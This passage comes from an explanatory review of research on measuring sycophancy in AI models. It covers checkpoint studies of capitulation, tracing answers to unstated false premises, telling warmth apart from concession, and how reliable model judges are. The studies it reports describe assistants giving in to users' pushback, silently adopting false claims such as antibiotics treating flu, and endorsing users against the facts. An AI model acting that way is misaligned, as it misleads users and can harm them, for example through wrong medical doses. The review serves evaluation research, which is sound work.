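Huang and Cai applied these measures to 741 checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of 30 open models. Most of the models already gave in to users before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when developers added data containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. Capitulation typically changed by about 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some models and falling in others. This makes it hard to attribute sycophancy to approval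 training alone, although that training can still strengthen it.

Post-training mattered more for which questions a model gave in on. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant share the base model Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut item, an opposing opinion raised the probability of abandoning the verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model.

To study this pattern across all the questions, Huang and Cai tried to predict a released model's weak spots from other checkpoints. They measured how much the prediction error shrank when they used a checkpoint's responses under pressure as well as its responses without pressure. A model's own preference-training checkpoint removed 85 to 98% of the remaining error on moral questions. The best checkpoint from a different assistant with the same base removed at most 44%, and the base model removed at most 15%. An evaluator who knows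 where one assistant gives in therefore can't assume that a closely related one has the same weaknesses.

The study's treatment of commitments is narrow. The verdicts are single words, the user gives no reasons, and a change counts equally whether it introduces an error or corrects one. But an evaluator could easily extend the design by adding versions in which the user supports each side with good evidence. How much more the model changes its verdicts in those versions would show how well it distinguishes evidence from bare opinion.

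### Answers that rest on unstated claims

An assistant can rely on a claim without repeating it. Suppose a user's first message falsely claims that antibiotics treat flu. The assistant summarises the user's situation as "flu, wants an antibiotic" and gives a dose several turns later. The dose depends on the false claim, but an evaluator who checks what the reply drew on may find only the summary.

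In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this problem provenance collapse. In their example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will give a full refund. Standard attribution, which scores all the earlier turns at once, traces this claim to the message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. The claim came from the assistant's earlier decision that the customer was eligible. The assistant based that decision on the customer's health reason and an insurance record it had found using the customer's ID.

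Their method, Tokengeist, traces the answer back in steps:

1. It scores the earlier sentences by how much they contributed to the passage in question, for example using the model's attention, which reflects how strongly the model draws on each earlier word.
2. It gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence and keeps up to three turns.
3. If a turn came from the user or the developer, it stops there.
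4. If a turn contains a tool's result, it goes to the assistant's request for that result.
5. If a turn came from the assistant, it repeats the process on that turn, up to eight levels deep.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 685 conversations in which assistants used tools. Across four open models, standard attribution found 11 to 38% of the original sources, and Tokengeist found 82 to 94%. Tokengeist was less good at recovering the exact links when a claim combined several sources, scoring 52% compared with 23% for standard attribution. Other language models produced the reference answers and people checked a sample, so these scores measure agreement with careful annotation, not with what happened inside the model. It is also unclear how well the method would work in ordinary chats without tools.

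Tracing an answer to the user's message doesn't show that the assistant accepted what the user said. If a user claims that antibiotics shorten the flu, a trace could lead back to that claim from either "Ask for amoxicillin" or "antibiotics won't shorten your flu". The premise may also come from the model's training, in which case its source isn't in the transcript.

Tracing is therefore best for finding candidates, which a judge can then test by asking whether the advice would still make sense if the claim were false. If amoxicillin doesn't treat the flu, giving a dose for it makes no sense, but advice about rest and water still does. When the assistant should use a claim, the evaluator can change it and run the conversation again. If the fever has lasted one day instead of three, the advice about antivirals should become more urgent. If the advice stays the same, the assistant has probably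 ignored the fever.

### Friendly replies that don't give in

A polite phrase is poor evidence of a concession. In Kim and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both told users they were "absolutely right to push back". Gemini then usually explained why its diagnosis still stood, and kept 92% of its diagnoses through all four pushbacks, while Claude usually argued for the user's view and kept 16%. Counting such phrases would have missed most of the difference between the models.

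Pulipaka and colleagues tested for this confusion with 50 pairs of replies to personal questions. Both replies in a pair opened with the same warm sentence, but one reached a conclusion that the facts supported and the other simply endorsed the user. The emotional validation scorer from ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, flagged every sound reply and 96% of the endorsements. A judge that Pulipaka and colleagues built flagged the same share of endorsements but none of the sound replies. They also created the replies, so their judge's success is less surprising than ELEPHANT's failure to separate the pairs.

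Confusing warmth with agreement can also make assistants worse. When Pulipaka and colleagues prompted Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%, but the share of relevant scenarios in which it mishandled what users had shared about their feelings rose from 5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 25% without making its replies colder. The researchers tuned this prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

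People's opinions may also depend more on what an assistant argues than on how agreeable it sounds. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in Britain about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers scored the model's arguments separately from its manner, such as praise and hedging. When the model had a position to maintain, people's opinions moved towards that position. Socially sycophantic behaviour appeared in nearly every conversation and affected how people experienced the conversation, but it was not associated with changes of opinion. The study could easily have missed an effect, though, because there were few conversations without such behaviour to compare.

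An evaluator should record the assistant's position and its tone separately. "That must be frustrating, but antibiotics won't help" is warm and concedes nothing. "Antibiotics might possibly help a little" sounds cautious, but it gives up part of a correct claim.

### Who labels the commitments?

Someone has to decide what the assistant accepted before anyone can calculate the rates. Researchers usually have a language model do this and compare a sample of its labels with people's. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa:

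κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is how often two raters agree and p<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. This κ is unrelated to Huang and Cai's. Hong and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o agreed 81% of the time on whether a model had corrected a false presupposition. They would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance, so κ was only 0.63.

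The table compares this with other labels. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency-care visits in which patients pressed the model to give in.

| What the raters judged | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model gave in to a patient (*SycoEval-EM*) | A language model and two physicians | κ = 0.96 |
| Whether it kept an assigned position (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-4o and people | κ = 0.92 |
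| Whether it challenged a stereotype (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-4o and people | κ = 0.69 |
| Whether it corrected a false presupposition (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-4o and people | κ = 0.63 |
| How sycophantic a conversation was, from 1 to 4 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | People with each other | Weighted κ = 0.60 |
| Arguments and manner in voice conversations (Frantzi and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and each of two people | 92% and 90%, not corrected for chance |

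Raters agree well on whether a model gave in to an explicit request or dropped an explicit position. They agree less when the model has to notice something the user took for granted, which is where silent adoption happens. None of these figures covers a full commitment record, which would also show who introduced each claim and whether anyone had withdrawn it. Agreement on such a record would probably be lower, since the models that labelled dialogue moves for PERSUASIO often made mistakes.

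The choice of judge can also change the results. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval's strongest test on 400 questions. GPT-4o graded 93 of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash graded only 40 of the same answers that way. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) compared two judges on SYCON Bench. The judges agreed closely on debates (kappa 0.88), but flip rates for false presuppositions differed systematically between them.

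Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low rate. Suppose an assistant adopts 5% of unsupported claims, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time in both directions. The judge will catch 4.5 of every 5 adoptions but also flag 9.5 of the other 95 cases, and so report a rate of 14%. If the evaluator has measured the judge's error rates on a sample that people labelled, the true rate can be recovered:

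(0.14 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 0.05

A new version of the assistant may write differently and lead the judge to make different mistakes, so the evaluator should check the judge again for each version.

Labeling whether a claim deserved acceptance is harder, because the answer depends on what information the assistant had at the time. Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by writing the conversations themselves. If they decide in advance that the claim about antibiotics is false and that the pneumonia test is real, the judge only has to label how the assistant treated each.

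Carefully constructed tests can sometimes be scored without a judge. Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, built tests of coherence, including one on speaker commitment, from pairs of texts in which one version breaks a rule of ordinary discourse. A model passes if it gives the words in the broken version a lower probability. An evaluator could build a pair in which the assistant says that antibiotics don't work on flu, then recommends one for the flu in one version and for the pneumonia in the other. This would show whether the model can recognise the broken commitment, though it might still break one in its own replies.

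In unscripted conversations, people should label a sample in which the assistant's position is only implicit, because judges are least reliable there. The model under test should not label its own concessions. Such self-labeling was the weakness of PERSUASIO's formal ranking.
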